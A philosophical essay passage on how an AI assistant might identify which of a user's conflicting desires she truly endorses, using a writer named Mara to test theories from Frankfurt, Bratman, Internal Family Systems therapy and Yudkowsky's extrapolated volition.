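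This stops the regress more convincingly than any of Frankfurt's replies. If Mara asks whether she should be moved by the desire to act for reasons, she is asking for a reason, so the desire is already moving her. She could lose the desire, perhaps through exhaustion, but then she would have stopped deliberating rather than decided against the desire.

However, we learn very little about Mara in particular from a motive that everyone who deliberates must share. She has reasons both to write her chapter, which is due on Monday, and to see a friend who has just lost her job. The desire to act for reasons does not determine how much each should weigh. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman argues that action has a constitutive aim, something that makes for success in any action. Such an aim may rule out behaviour that makes no sense, but Mara could presumably achieve it either by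 writing or by seeing her friend.

*Agency and Alienation* argues, against Velleman, that we should recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits instead of searching for an agent inside the mind. This view has some merit for a helper, who can ring Mara and ask her. But Mara has already given the assistant different answers to different questions, so asking the whole person does not settle which answer to act on.

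### Policies that hold a life together

The philosopher Michael Bratman, best known for his work on planning, starts from the fact that people live through time. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he says that adults reflect on their motives, form plans and policies, and see themselves as carrying out projects that take years. In his view, people use intentions to organise and coordinate what they do at different times. According to a review of his collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the central idea of his later essays is that people can also form intentions or policies about their own deliberation.

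Bratman calls policies of this kind self-governing. For example, Mara might have a policy of treating the book as a good reason to decline weekday invitations and giving no weight to what the writers' group would think. The policy affects how she decides without dictating what she does on any given evening.

Bratman explains why such policies have authority by drawing on John Locke's approach to personal identity, on which psychological connections make someone the same person over time. An intention that Mara forms in spring and carries out in autumn is one such connection. Self-governing policies create and support many of these connections, so Bratman thinks Mara is directing her own life when these policies guide her. Their authority comes from this role and not from a further endorsement, although he also requires that they not conflict with her other self-governing policies.

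If a policy were only another desire, Watson's objection would apply to it too. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action now widely agree with Bratman that intentions cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. A policy also comes with a presumption against reopening the matter. Mara's wish to write can fade for a week without her changing her mind about anything, but she would have to change her mind to drop her policy about weekdays.

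But a stable plan is not necessarily the person's own. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, mentions an unwilling addict who still makes plans. Such a man might arrange his month around his supplier and hate every part of it. Bratman could answer that the addict has plans for getting the drug but no policy of treating his craving as a reason. That is a good answer, but it does not cover every case. Mara might have adopted her weekday rule after a humiliating review and kept it for ten years out of fear. It would then be exactly the right kind of policy, and it would have organised a decade of her life.

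Policies are useful to an assistant because they leave traces. If Mara turns down most weekday invitations but makes an exception whenever a friend is in trouble, her calendar will show the pattern. But an assistant that looked only for policies would miss her friendships, since hardly anyone adopts a policy of having friends. Those friendships also connect her past to her present, and over a longer period than her policies do.

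### Recognising the final endorsement

Satisfaction, values, the desire to act for reasons and self-governing policies can all end the series of endorsements. A decision can end it too, although its authority remains in doubt. The commitment Frankfurt proposed in 1971 ends it only if we can explain what makes a commitment decisive. Velleman and Bratman answer Watson best, because they explain why the last item in the series is more than another competing desire.

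These replies are all still circular. To apply any of them to Mara, the assistant would have to know something it could learn only if it already had a view about which part of her reflects.

| Reply | Where the endorsing stops | What the assistant would have to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 and 1987 | A decisive commitment or decision | Whether Mara decided, or one part got its way that evening |
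| Frankfurt, 1992 | The absence of any wish to change | Which restlessness is hers |
| Watson | The values she would state in a cool moment | Which moments are cool |
| Velleman | The desire to act for reasons | Which considerations are her reasons and which are excuses |
| Bratman | Self-governing policies | Which patterns are policies and which are habits or fears |

One option is to stop the endorsing when Mara is satisfied. If the assistant tried a week of 0 and 15, her wish for company would make her restless. The restlessness counts against the new arrangement if it is hers, but not if it comes only from a part of her that she has rejected. The assistant has to settle which it is before it can say whether she is satisfied.

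Watson's account leads to the same choice. He observes that a desire can colour a person's judgement, so that she is inclined to call its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. On Friday at six, Mara says that nothing matters more than her friends. The assistant could attribute this to a lonely afternoon and rely on what she said on Tuesday morning. But on Tuesday she had just finished a good chapter, which may have coloured her judgement too. The assistant can prefer what she said on Tuesday only if it already believes that she judges clearly when she has been writing.

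Circular reasoning can still be useful if it eliminates some of the candidates. The assistant could guess which process is Mara's reflection, check whether that process approves of being the one to decide, and drop the guess if it doesn't. But several guesses may pass this test.

Kulveit and Hadshar make this point in *The self-unalignment problem*. They consider an AI system that tries to resolve a person's conflicts by considering her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences. They argue that naive versions only move the conflict up a level, where it is between equilibria, or stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences. They suspect that humans have many equilibria, possibly infinitely many. They don't prove this, but it is easy to construct a case in which it holds.

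### Parts that endorse one another

The following model is an original illustration and does not come from Kulveit and Hadshar. It treats Mara as a book part, a friends part and a watcher. Each part has one unit of endorsement to divide among the three, including itself.

| Endorsement from | To book | To watcher | To friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book part | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Watcher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
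| Friends part | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Endorsement from a part with more authority should count for more. So a part's authority is the total endorsement it receives, with each contribution multiplied by the authority of the part it comes from. Write b, w and f for the authority of the book part, the watcher and the friends part, and let them add up to 1. An assignment of authority is stable if it satisfies three equations:

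- b = 0.6b + 0.5w
- w = 0.4b + 0.5w
- f = f

The first two equations both reduce to 4b = 5w, and the third holds for any f. In the order book, watcher, friends, one stable assignment is therefore (5/9, 4/9, 0) and another is (0, 0, 1). Any mixture of the two is also stable, so there are infinitely many stable assignments.

Suppose the assistant divides the 15 hours in proportion to authority and counts the watcher's share towards the book. Then every split, from no hours for friends to all 15, corresponds to a stable assignment of authority. If the assistant starts by giving the friends part two thirds of the authority, to match Mara's present week, that part will keep two thirds however often the assistant repeats the calculation. If the assistant starts by giving each part one third, it will arrive at 5 hours for friends and 10 for the book. In both cases the result repeats the assistant's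 starting assumption about how much authority the friends part has.

Small changes in the endorsements can remove this freedom, but they replace it with something just as bad.

| Change | Stable authority (book, watcher, friends) | Hours for friends |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any mixture of (5/9, 4/9, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | Anything from 0 to 15 |
| The friends part gives 0.1 to the watcher | (5/9, 4/9, 0) | 0 |
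| The watcher moves 0.1 from itself to friends | (0, 0, 1) | 15 |
| Both | About (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) | About 4.6 |

With the first of these changes, the friends part keeps nine tenths of its authority each round and receives nothing from the others, so its share halves in about seven rounds and eventually vanishes. If it gave away 0.001 each round instead of 0.1, it would still lose everything, but more slowly. The watcher's concession has the opposite effect, because authority then flows to the friends part and never comes back.

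When both parts concede something, the outcome depends on the ratio of their concessions. If the friends part gives 0.1 and the watcher 0.01, friends get about 40 minutes a week. If the amounts are reversed, they get over 12 hours. No assistant could measure Mara's attitudes precisely enough to tell these cases apart. A part can also lose everything by admitting that the other side has some merit. The rule is wrong to penalise this, since in a person we would usually take such an admission as a sign of having reflected.

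The reasoning becomes circular as soon as the assistant tries to fill in the numbers. Suppose Mara says on her way to dinner, "I was right to stay in last night." If the assistant attributes this to the friends part, it counts as a concession to the watcher, and friends could end up with no hours. If the assistant attributes it to the watcher, which already approves of staying in, nothing changes. Her words are the same in both cases, so the assistant has to decide which part they belong to before it can count them.

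A simpler rule, under which the assistant just added up the endorsement each part receives and ignored authority, would be less sensitive. In the original case the totals would be 1.1 for the book part, 0.9 for the watcher and 1 for the friends part, which gives friends 5 hours. A concession of 0.1 from the friends part would reduce this only to 4.5. But the simpler rule gives every part an equal say, so if the assistant redescribed the book-loving motives as two parts, perhaps ambition and love of the craft, friends would drop from 5 hours to 3.75 although nothing about Mara had changed.

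Kulveit and Hadshar also consider giving every part more capacity to think and then letting the parts bargain. They are unsure whether this would preserve the person's present balance, or whether it should. They also discuss Andrew Critch's theorem about parties with different beliefs who share a decision-making system. If the system's policy is Pareto-optimal, it must over time give priority to whichever party's beliefs better predict what the system observes. Under such a policy, if Mara's book part forecast her weeks more accurately, the book would get more of her time. Kulveit and Hadshar call this result "somewhat cruel", and it is hard to see why forecasting well should make a part's wishes more truly hers.

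Mara's assistant should therefore try different ways of assigning her remarks to parts before it acts on any of them. If the number of hours for friends barely changes, it can go ahead without knowing which part reflects. If the number ranges from 0 to 15, the assistant should tell her that her endorsements don't determine the number and leave the hours as they are until she changes them herself.

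## An answer from therapy: a Self that is not one of the parts

Mara's assistant could not say which of her parts does the reflecting, so it could not tell when an endorsement was hers. Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy, offers a way around this problem. Its founder, the American family therapist Richard Schwartz, argues in *Introduction to the Internal Family Systems Model* (2001) that when a person's parts stop interfering, a Self remains that is not one of them. He thinks this Self is who the person really is. If he is right, the assistant does not have to choose among the book part, the friends part and the watcher. It can wait until they stop interfering and ask Mara then.

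### Managers, firefighters, exiles and the Self

According to McAllen (2025), in *Trauma's New Look*, Schwartz came to the idea after he tried and failed, in about 1981, to cure young people with bulimia by changing how their families got on. He asked the young people why it had not worked. They described a critic that attacked them whenever something went wrong, a part that felt worthless under the attack, and a binge that rescued them from the feeling. He began to treat these voices as he had treated quarrelling relatives.

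The three roles in that story became the therapy's basic vocabulary. An exile is a part that carries old pain, often from childhood, and that the person keeps out of mind. Managers run daily life so that nothing stirs up the exile, for instance by striving, pleasing people or criticising. If something stirs it up anyway, firefighters quickly suppress the feeling, perhaps with drink, food or self-harm. Schwartz's Center for Self Leadership says in an outline of the model that managers and firefighters have the same goal and differ only in their methods. It also says that no part is bad and that each intends something good for the person. Therapy is meant to free parts from extreme roles without getting rid of them.

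Schwartz lists eight qualities of the Self: calmness, clarity, curiosity, compassion, confidence, courage, creativity and connectedness. He believes that everyone is born with them and that fear, anger and shame merely cover them up. Few people act from the Self all the time, and he says that he often falls well short of it. The Center's outline calls the Self a "different level of entity" from the parts. Schwartz means his claims about parts literally too. In a later book, which McAllen quotes, Schwartz denies that parts are symbols or metaphors.

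### A session, step by step

Schwartz describes a client called Ted, who has felt oppressed by an inner critic for as long as he can remember. Ted first turns his attention to the critic and locates it in his head. When Schwartz asks how he feels towards it, Ted says he hates it.

An IFS therapist takes the hatred as a sign that a second part has joined in, since the Self does not hate. A person is "blended" with a part when its feelings and beliefs have taken over her own view, and "unblending" means getting some distance from it. So Schwartz has Ted ask the part that hates the critic to separate from him, and Ted reports that it agrees. When Schwartz repeats his first question, Ted says in a calmer voice that he wonders why the critic feels the need to treat him this way. His image of the critic also changes, from a giant, menacing figure of his father to something smaller and younger.

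Now Ted can listen, and he comes to think that the critic pushes him to perform perfectly so that nobody else will find fault with him. He feels grateful to it and then sorry for it. In a later stage, called "unburdening", the client goes back to the memories that forced a part into its role. Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress*, describe this stage as imagined exposure to traumatic material, with the client in control. Schwartz says he has little to do by then, because clients in this state seem to know what each part needs.

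Most of the method depends on asking the client how they feel towards the part. Ally and colleagues call the tone of the answer a "diagnostic signal" that shows whether the Self or another part is present. If the tone is hostile or fearful, the therapist unblends the client from the other part and asks again. Schwartz had to do this two or three times with some of his early clients.

### The watcher in Mara's session

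Suppose a therapist takes Mara through these steps, starting with the watcher. She notices it as a tight jaw and the sentence "I want to be someone who works." The therapist asks how she feels towards it, and she says she is sick of it because it spoils every party. The therapist attributes this resentment to the friends part, and Mara asks that part to step back. When the therapist asks again, she says she is curious why the watcher never lets up. Then she thinks of a humiliating review she got ten years ago, and it seems to her that the scolding began that spring.

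In IFS terms, the watcher is a manager, and the exile is the part of Mara that still feels the shame of that review. If she tends to ring a friend whenever a chapter reminds her of the review, a firefighter may be prompting some of her evenings out.

The watcher's disapproval now looks like an attempt to prevent another humiliation rather than a judgment about how to weigh the book against her friendships. If the shame eased, she might stop minding her evenings out, or she might go on writing most nights and enjoy it more. The session would not by itself yield a number of hours. But if she said calmly at the end that 9 hours for friends and 6 for the book seemed right to her, under IFS the assistant would treat this as the Self's decision.

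### How this differs from ranking desires

On Frankfurt's theory, the watcher's wish for the book to win could settle which desire is Mara's own. IFS regards the watcher's contempt for her wish for company as part of the problem. In IFS, authority comes from a state in which Mara wants to understand all her parts and has no stake in which one wins. A desire can't gain that authority by being about other desires. In that state, she listens to the friends part even if all her higher-order attitudes oppose it. The regress of endorsements also ends, because the theory puts nothing behind the Self that might disapprove of it.

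The model is still partly a hierarchy, however, because the Self outranks the parts. According to the Center's outline, they give the Self their input and then respect its final decision.

It is also doubtful that the Self has no stake. Schwartz says people are attracted by the "lack of agenda" of someone led by the Self. Mariel Pastor, a lead trainer in the method, recalls in the IFS Talks interview *Befriending Self-like Parts with Mariel Pastor* that the trainings often used to teach that the Self has no agenda. She welcomes a later clarification, which she thinks came from Schwartz, that the Self has no agenda but does have a sense of purpose. Its purpose is to unify the parts, restore balance and help them heal.

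This purpose would count against 0 and 15 in Mara's calendar if the friends part stayed miserable, even if she admired writers who had given up everything for one book. Someone can reasonably prefer a lopsided life to a harmonious one, but a helper who waits for the Self, as IFS describes it, has already favored harmony.

### When a part passes for the Self

The mistake that matters most here is taking a part for the Self, and IFS calls such a part a Self-like part. A definition from the 2020 edition of Schwartz's textbook, quoted by IFS Talks, describes it as a manager that can appear to be the Self. It often looks like the person at her present age. It is kind and takes care of others, but it has an agenda and keeps the exiles out of mind. Common therapist mistakes in the Center's outline include talking to a part in the belief that it is the Self and thinking that the Self is doing the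 work when a part is.

Pastor and her interviewers discuss several signs of a Self-like part. She notices urgency or effort, as if the client were trying too hard, or a detachment that lacks warmth. A client may see an image of herself beside the part, whereas if she were in the Self, she would be with the part directly. Therapy may stall, or an exile may refuse comfort. The official manual for the first level of training, which Pastor edited, adds that if burdens come back, the Self wasn't leading the process.

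None of these signs gives a practitioner an independent way to tell the Self from a Self-like part. Urgency and warmth have to be judged by feel, and warmth is a weak guide because the typical Self-like part is caring. Pastor also describes firefighter parts that flood a client with peace and love just as the client gets close to something painful. The question about the image at least has a definite answer, but Pastor notes that some people are more visual than others, and only the theory links the answer to the Self.

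The remaining signs come too late to help with a decision, and they are hard to test. If lasting improvement means that the Self was leading and a relapse means that it wasn't, then no result could count against the theory. Pastor avoids this problem by allowing that a burden may return, or a session may stall, for other reasons. But then we can't tell from a relapse whether the Self was leading. To test this properly, several therapists could watch recordings of sessions, without knowing how the clients fared, and mark when each client was in the Self. We could then see whether the therapists agreed and whether their marks predicted relapse better than a simple rating of calm.

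Mara's case shows a gap in the procedure. The therapist does another round of unblending if the client expresses hostility towards a part, but stops asking once the client expresses warmth. The book part and the watcher are allies, so if the book part were shaping Mara's answers from the start, she would say straight away that she was grateful to the watcher. Ted also felt grateful at the end of his session, so a therapist could easily mistake Mara's book part for the Self.

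A partial remedy is for the therapist to also ask Mara how she feels towards the friends part, since the Self is supposed to feel compassion for every part. If the gratitude came from the book part, it will probably turn into impatience. This exposes an answer that comes from one side of the conflict, but the therapist could still be misled by a part that cannot bear conflict, speaks gently of everyone and likes 9 and 6 because it sounds like a compromise. Pastor herself mentions pleasers and caretakers as parts that a therapist may mistake for the Self.

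### Whether the therapy helps

The oldest of the main trials, which had Schwartz among its investigators, tested IFS in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Shadick and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 39 patients to nine months of a group treatment based on IFS and 40 to a control group that received educational material by post. A year after treatment ended, the IFS group was still doing better on joint pain, self-compassion and depressive symptoms, all of which patients rated themselves. The difference in depressive symptoms averaged 3.2 points on a scale from 0 to 63. Because the control patients had no therapist or group, the trial cannot separate the effect of IFS from the effect of company and attention.

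A 2017 pilot study by Haddock and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, between IFS and cognitive behavioural therapy, in 37 female students with depression. Symptoms declined under both treatments, with no significant difference in how much or how fast, according to the result quoted in Matuschak's online notes, *Internal family systems*.

The best evidence on trauma comes from *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned half of its 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to an online course based on IFS and half to a nature-based stress reduction course. Both courses had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Clinicians rated symptoms in a standard interview and found that they fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between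 the groups. The IFS patients attended more group sessions and were more satisfied with them.

With 30 people in each arm, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either programme. But the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, lists the control as an "attention placebo", so it was not meant to be a rival treatment. The Foundation for Self Leadership, IFS Institute's non-profit partner, funded the trial, according to the institute's *New Research Milestone*. The institute says that the research team worked independently, and it accepts that clinical research on IFS is at an early stage.

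The most striking result comes from Hodgdon and colleagues, including Schwartz, who treated adults with PTSD who had suffered several kinds of childhood trauma. A month after treatment, 92% no longer met the criteria for PTSD, according to the Australian Psychological Society. The IFS Institute describes the study as a feasibility pilot with no control group. People often seek help when they are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway, so we cannot tell how much of the 92% to credit to the therapy. *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It found that symptoms and craving declined among ten people treated for both PTSD and a substance use disorder.

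Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene think the therapy is more popular than this evidence justifies. In *Internal Family Systems* (2024), they count more than 45,000 therapists who mention it in one American directory. They worry most about clients with psychosis or severe dissociation. These clients may have trouble keeping track of what is real, and talk of separate selves might disorganise them further. The American Psychological Association's head of practice told McAllen that the experts behind the association's new PTSD guideline want much more research before they could recommend IFS.

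People who take part in IFS programmes tend to get better, but there is little evidence yet that they improve more than they would in another structured programme with the same amount of attention. That may be enough for a therapist who wants an acceptable option for patients who like IFS. But it doesn't establish whether Mara's assistant should plan her calendar around what she wants when she is calm.

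### Whether there is a Self

A treatment can work even if the theory behind it is false. In the trial by Joss and colleagues, patients in the nature programme also improved, though nobody taught them to look for a Self. Schwartz could answer that they found it anyway, since he thinks people also reach it through meditation, sport or watching a sunset. But if any programme that helps can count as having released the Self, the success of IFS is no special evidence for the Self.

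Ally, Veltz and colleagues come closer to the question because they looked at what changed along with the symptoms. Of 30 patients who enrolled in the group programme, 24 completed the study. Self-compassion rose, and so did decentering, the ability to observe one's thoughts without being absorbed in them. Larger increases in these scores tended to accompany larger falls in PTSD symptoms. The study had no control group and could not show which change came first, as its authors acknowledge. It also used questionnaires that other researchers had developed for work on mindfulness. At most, it supports the view that a kinder attitude to one's own mind goes with recovery, which many people would expect without having heard of the Self.

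Schwartz's own argument rests on what he saw in his clients. Some had been abused daily as children and never comforted, yet they suddenly spoke with great compassion once their parts had stepped back. He reasoned that they could not have learned this from the people who raised them and must have been born with it. But they could have learned it from teachers, neighbours or characters in stories, or from a patient therapist who showed them how to talk kindly to a frightened part.

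He also reports that when he asked clients which part was present in this state, they replied that it was not a part but who they really were. But he had found the state by asking one voice after another to step back until the client became compassionate, and then stopping, so whatever remained was bound to be compassionate. A therapist who instead stopped when clients became defiant could report just as regularly that defiance lies underneath.

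The contemplative traditions that Schwartz cites as independent support agree that people can quieten their usual thoughts and feel freer and more compassionate, but they disagree about what this reveals. Some speak of "no-self", which he takes to mean no parts.

Clients may also be responding to suggestion. When McAllen interviewed Schwartz, she told him she was sceptical of IFS. He asked her to find the scepticism in her body, addressed it as a part, and told her to ask it, "What is it afraid would happen if it wasn't so skeptical?" The question assumes that her doubt is a part and that it is afraid, so she can't answer that she doubts IFS because the trials are small. A client who wants to get better and trusts her therapist may well come up with a fear.

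Brownstone and colleagues think that telling some clients how to label their parts could be dangerous. They also report that former clients have sued IFS practitioners over false memories, and they suggest that dividing the person into parts may have contributed. The lawsuits do not establish that the memories were false, but the risk is a reason to check a client's account where possible. Mara's review exists, but it may not have started the scolding. Her old messages might show that she was already calling herself lazy at university.

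### Doing without an inner person

Schema therapy, which the American psychologist Jeffrey Young developed, also divides a person into something like parts, which it calls modes: child modes, critical or demanding parent modes, and coping modes. Its counterpart to the Self is the "healthy adult", which comforts the vulnerable child, sets limits on the impulsive one and stands up to the punitive parent. But the healthy adult is itself a mode, and the therapist helps to build it by showing the client what such an adult would say. Schwartz rejects the idea that clients lack something a therapist has to supply.

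Schema therapy has the advantage, for a helper, of being open about where the standard comes from. If Mara's healthy adult settles on 9 and 6, everyone involved can take into account that her therapist helped to shape the standpoint from which she judges. If the same words come from her Self, the theory encourages them to think that the therapist merely uncovered that standpoint.

Another approach keeps Schwartz's roles but explains them as ordinary mechanisms. Kaj Sotala's LessWrong essay *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) begins with a robot that has to avoid repeating disasters. The robot stores a record of each disaster (an exile). Some of its processes steer it away from situations that resemble the record (managers), and others take drastic action when danger seems close (firefighters). None of these needs to be a little person. Sotala has also said that many subagents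 could emerge from a single kind of process working on contradictory beliefs or goals, and that he does not know how he would test one possibility against the other.

In such a model, the Self can be the way a mind works when no alarm is distorting what it notices, rather than an extra member of the system. That would explain why the state feels like clarity and why people reach it by very different routes. It would also weaken the case for letting the Self decide. Silencing a false alarm helps Mara see her options accurately, but she could still be torn between the book and her friends. Some alarms are also accurate. If her oldest friend has stopped ringing, a twinge of panic may alert her to a problem with the friendship that she would miss if she were calm.

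The assistant can still borrow from the therapy without believing in a Self. If Mara speaks of one of her wishes with contempt or dread, it should not yet treat what she says as a decision about her hours. It can wait until she can explain what the book, the friends and the scolding each do for her, including the ones she likes least, and then ask her about the hours.

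## Third choice: the conditions of reflection and how to measure its result

An assistant that waits to question Mara until she can discuss all her wishes without contempt or dread has already put a condition on her reflection. It might also wait until she has slept, reread her manuscript, or learned that her oldest friend is moving abroad in the spring. Or, instead of waiting, it might try to work out what she would say if all these conditions were met. The assistant has to choose the conditions and then find out what Mara endorses under them.

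### Actual and idealised reflection

Actual reflection leaves evidence. Mara said on a calm afternoon that about 9 hours should go to friends and 6 to writing, and the assistant can ask whether she still thinks so. But she answered with the information and patience she had that day. If she didn't yet know about her friend's move, she would probably want to change her answer as soon as she heard.

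Idealised reflection is the thinking a person would do if she knew more, had longer or were calmer. Lewis's demand for full imaginative acquaintance is one such condition. Idealising can correct mistakes that actual reflection leaves in place. But nobody can observe the idealised person, so a helper has to predict what she would think. If the prediction differs from what the real person says, the helper may be unable to tell which of them is mistaken.

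*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should do what humankind would want under idealised conditions of reflection, as far as people's wishes then agreed. Much of the groundwork concerns one man, Fred, so a helper can apply it to Mara without the part about agreement between people.

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In the sense Yudkowsky calls "volition", Fred wants box B. Frankfurt uses the word differently. Knowing Fred's volition does not settle how to help him. A friend could advise him to ask for B, let him look inside, hand him B, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him choose wrongly so that he is more careful next time.

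Mara's assistant has similar options when it learns about her friend's move. It could predict how the news would change her mind and rearrange her spring without telling her, but it would do better to tell her and then ask what she wants. A helper should always do this when it can easily supply the missing condition for reflection, because then it can act on the person's answer instead of a prediction.

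### Becoming the person one wishes to be

Yudkowsky's idealised people know more, think faster, are "more the people we wished we were", and have grown up further together. The first two conditions are fairly easy to apply to Mara. She would know about the move, and with more thought she might realise that two of her friends would happily come to the same dinner, which would free an evening.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition with a darker story about Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. If we could look inside Fred's mind, we would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. We would also find that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his decision. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing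 out of Fred's volition.

The verdict on Fred has a lot of support. His moral belief, his hope for himself and his predicted regret all count against the killing, and his stated reason for it is false. The support is much weaker in Mara's case. She wishes she were someone who works, and if the assistant imagines her after she has become that person, she will presumably endorse 0 and 15. But imagining her that way decides the conflict in the watcher's favor before the reflection begins. The condition helps when a person is clear about who she wants to be and has fallen short of it, but it can't settle a conflict about who to be. Yudkowsky accepts that uncertainty about who to be may make hundreds of a person's other decisions harder to predict.

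Yudkowsky's later restatement, the wiki page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which others also edited, adds better self-control to the conditions. Self-control requires one motive to control another, so this condition is not neutral between motives. For Mara, it might mean declining an invitation so that she can finish a chapter, or staying to the end of a friend's birthday when she wants to get back to her desk.

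The condition about growing up together matters even for one person. Yudkowsky objects to extrapolating the person someone would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. But Mara might turn out quite differently if she talked things over for years with her writers' group rather than with her oldest friend. Yudkowsky suggests that some social influences may not be worth extrapolating, so somebody has to decide which ones to leave out.

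### How far to extrapolate

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* means the result is unpredictable, as when Mara might want any of several things next year. *Muddle* means her wishes conflict, as when she would resent a free evening for being lonely and a full one for being busy. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her. At a short distance, she would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible.

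He thinks someone helping a friend should stop at the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He says people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He thinks a superintelligent AI would need different precautions, partly because it might have a complete readout of a person's brain. Mara's assistant has only her messages and her calendar, so the rule for friends suits it better.

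Yudkowsky also gives distant extrapolations more power to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose the assistant predicts that in ten years Mara would regret having lost her friends. This is a reason to hold back from 0 and 15 even if she can't yet see why she would regret the loss. A prediction that she would come to be glad of 0 and 15 should count for much less. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the problem pending and call for a person rather than guess.

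### When the order of reflection changes the answer

Suppose Mara starts out thinking she should give 9 hours to friends, and that rereading her manuscript and spending a weekend with her oldest friend would each improve her judgement. Rereading the manuscript reminds her how good the book could be, and halves the number of hours she thinks she should give. The weekend reminds her what the friendship is like, and moves her answer halfway towards 15 hours.

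If she reads first, her answer falls to 4.5 hours for friends and then rises to 9.75. If she sees her friend first, it rises to 12 and then falls to 6. The two experiences are the same in both cases, but her final answers differ by nearly four hours. If she keeps alternating between them, her answer ends up swinging between 10 hours after each visit and 5 after each reading, so the result depends on when the assistant stops.

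Mara could perhaps learn to keep both experiences in mind, as an ideal reasoner would, and not be swayed by the latest. She would still need to decide how much weight to give each, and the first may have changed what she noticed in the second. She might find the manuscript cold after a weekend with her friend, or spend the visit thinking about chapter six if she had just spent a week with the manuscript.

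### Choosing among idealisations

The assistant needs a standard for choosing among these procedures. Full information seems a good candidate because it favours neither the book nor the friends. But Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that what counts as full information can't be determined from a person's preferences. In their view, every method of cleaning up preferences relies on outside judgements about what it is to live well or authentically. The same is true of proposals in economics to disregard choices people make under distorting conditions such as addiction, since someone has to decide which conditions distort.

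Even if the assistant could settle what Mara ought to know, she could not work out from the facts alone how to weigh a finished novel against a friendship. If she vividly remembered every evening of her life and had read every novel, she might also have tastes that the present Mara could not recognise.

The assistant could instead use Mara's own standards for good reflection. She trusts what she thinks on long walks and distrusts what she thinks after wine. This is sensible, but she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about her evenings. She may also be wrong about a method. If she kept concluding on her walks that she should drop all her friends, she could reasonably start to doubt her thinking there.

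Asking which method she would choose after ideal reflection is circular, as before, because the assistant would have to pick a method to find out. For example, three months at a writers' retreat might well persuade her that a retreat is the best place to think about how to live.

Edelman and colleagues describe a more modest test, which counts a change in someone's values as an improvement when, from her own point of view, it corrects an error or omission in what she valued before. Mara's response to the news of her friend's move would pass, since she can point to what she had left out. Her new admiration for retreats would pass only if she could say what it corrected.

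The assistant can also look for what the results of different ways of reflecting have in common. In the example of the manuscript and the weekend, every answer lies between 4.5 and 12 hours. No answer has more authority than the others, but none of these ways of reflecting leads to 0 or 15 hours.

### Why more observation is not enough

The assistant can't avoid these choices by studying what Mara does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behaviour fits any set of goals, even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They add that if the observer knows nothing about how rational she is, then whatever it does on her behalf, its loss under some possible set of goals is at least half the greatest loss possible.

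Researchers usually handle this by assuming that people choose better options more often. In the standard version, called noisy rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. Mara is twice as likely to spend an hour with friends as on the book, so under this assumption the hour with friends is worth about 0.69 units more to her (the natural logarithm of 2).

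This works if her mistakes are random. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people make systematic mistakes, which bias the inference. If Mara goes out every Friday because she finds it hard to say no, each Friday will count as further evidence that she values going out.

### Two systems in place of one

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) addresses this kind of problem by modelling the person as having two systems. In psychology, System 1 usually means fast, automatic thinking, and System 2 means slow, deliberate thinking. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from her behaviour. A simple example, much cruder than a full learning method, shows what such an inference has to assume.

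Suppose an automatic system fills some of Mara's hours and a deliberate system fills the rest. The assistant sees only the totals, 10 hours for friends and 5 for the book. It estimates the split that the deliberate system favours by taking the hours that system controls and scaling them up to a total of 15.

| What the automatic system does | What the deliberate system does | Split it favours (friends, book) |
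|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 hours with friends, 5 on the book | 10 and 5 |
| Takes her to friends for 7.5 hours | 2.5 hours with friends, 5 on the book | 5 and 10 |
| Takes her to friends for 10 hours | 5 hours on the book | 0 and 15 |
| Keeps her at her desk for 5 hours | 10 hours with friends | 15 and 0 |

All four rows fit her calendar exactly, so the calendar alone can't decide between them. To choose one, the assistant has to assume how often the automatic system is in control and which way it pulls. It must also assume that the deliberate system's goals are the ones that matter. The last row is easy to overlook. Someone can sit down at her desk out of pure habit, but people tend to think of work as deliberate and company as impulsive.

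The timing of Mara's decisions could give the assistant some evidence. Suppose she accepts a third of the invitations that arrive a week ahead, but two thirds of those that arrive on the day. If the early decisions are deliberate and the late ones mostly automatic, this supports the second row. But a week ahead, she may forget how much she will want company after a day alone with a chapter, in which case her late decisions are better informed.

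### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies the idea of inconsistent preferences to online platforms. In its model, a user can spend more time on a platform while getting less value from it.

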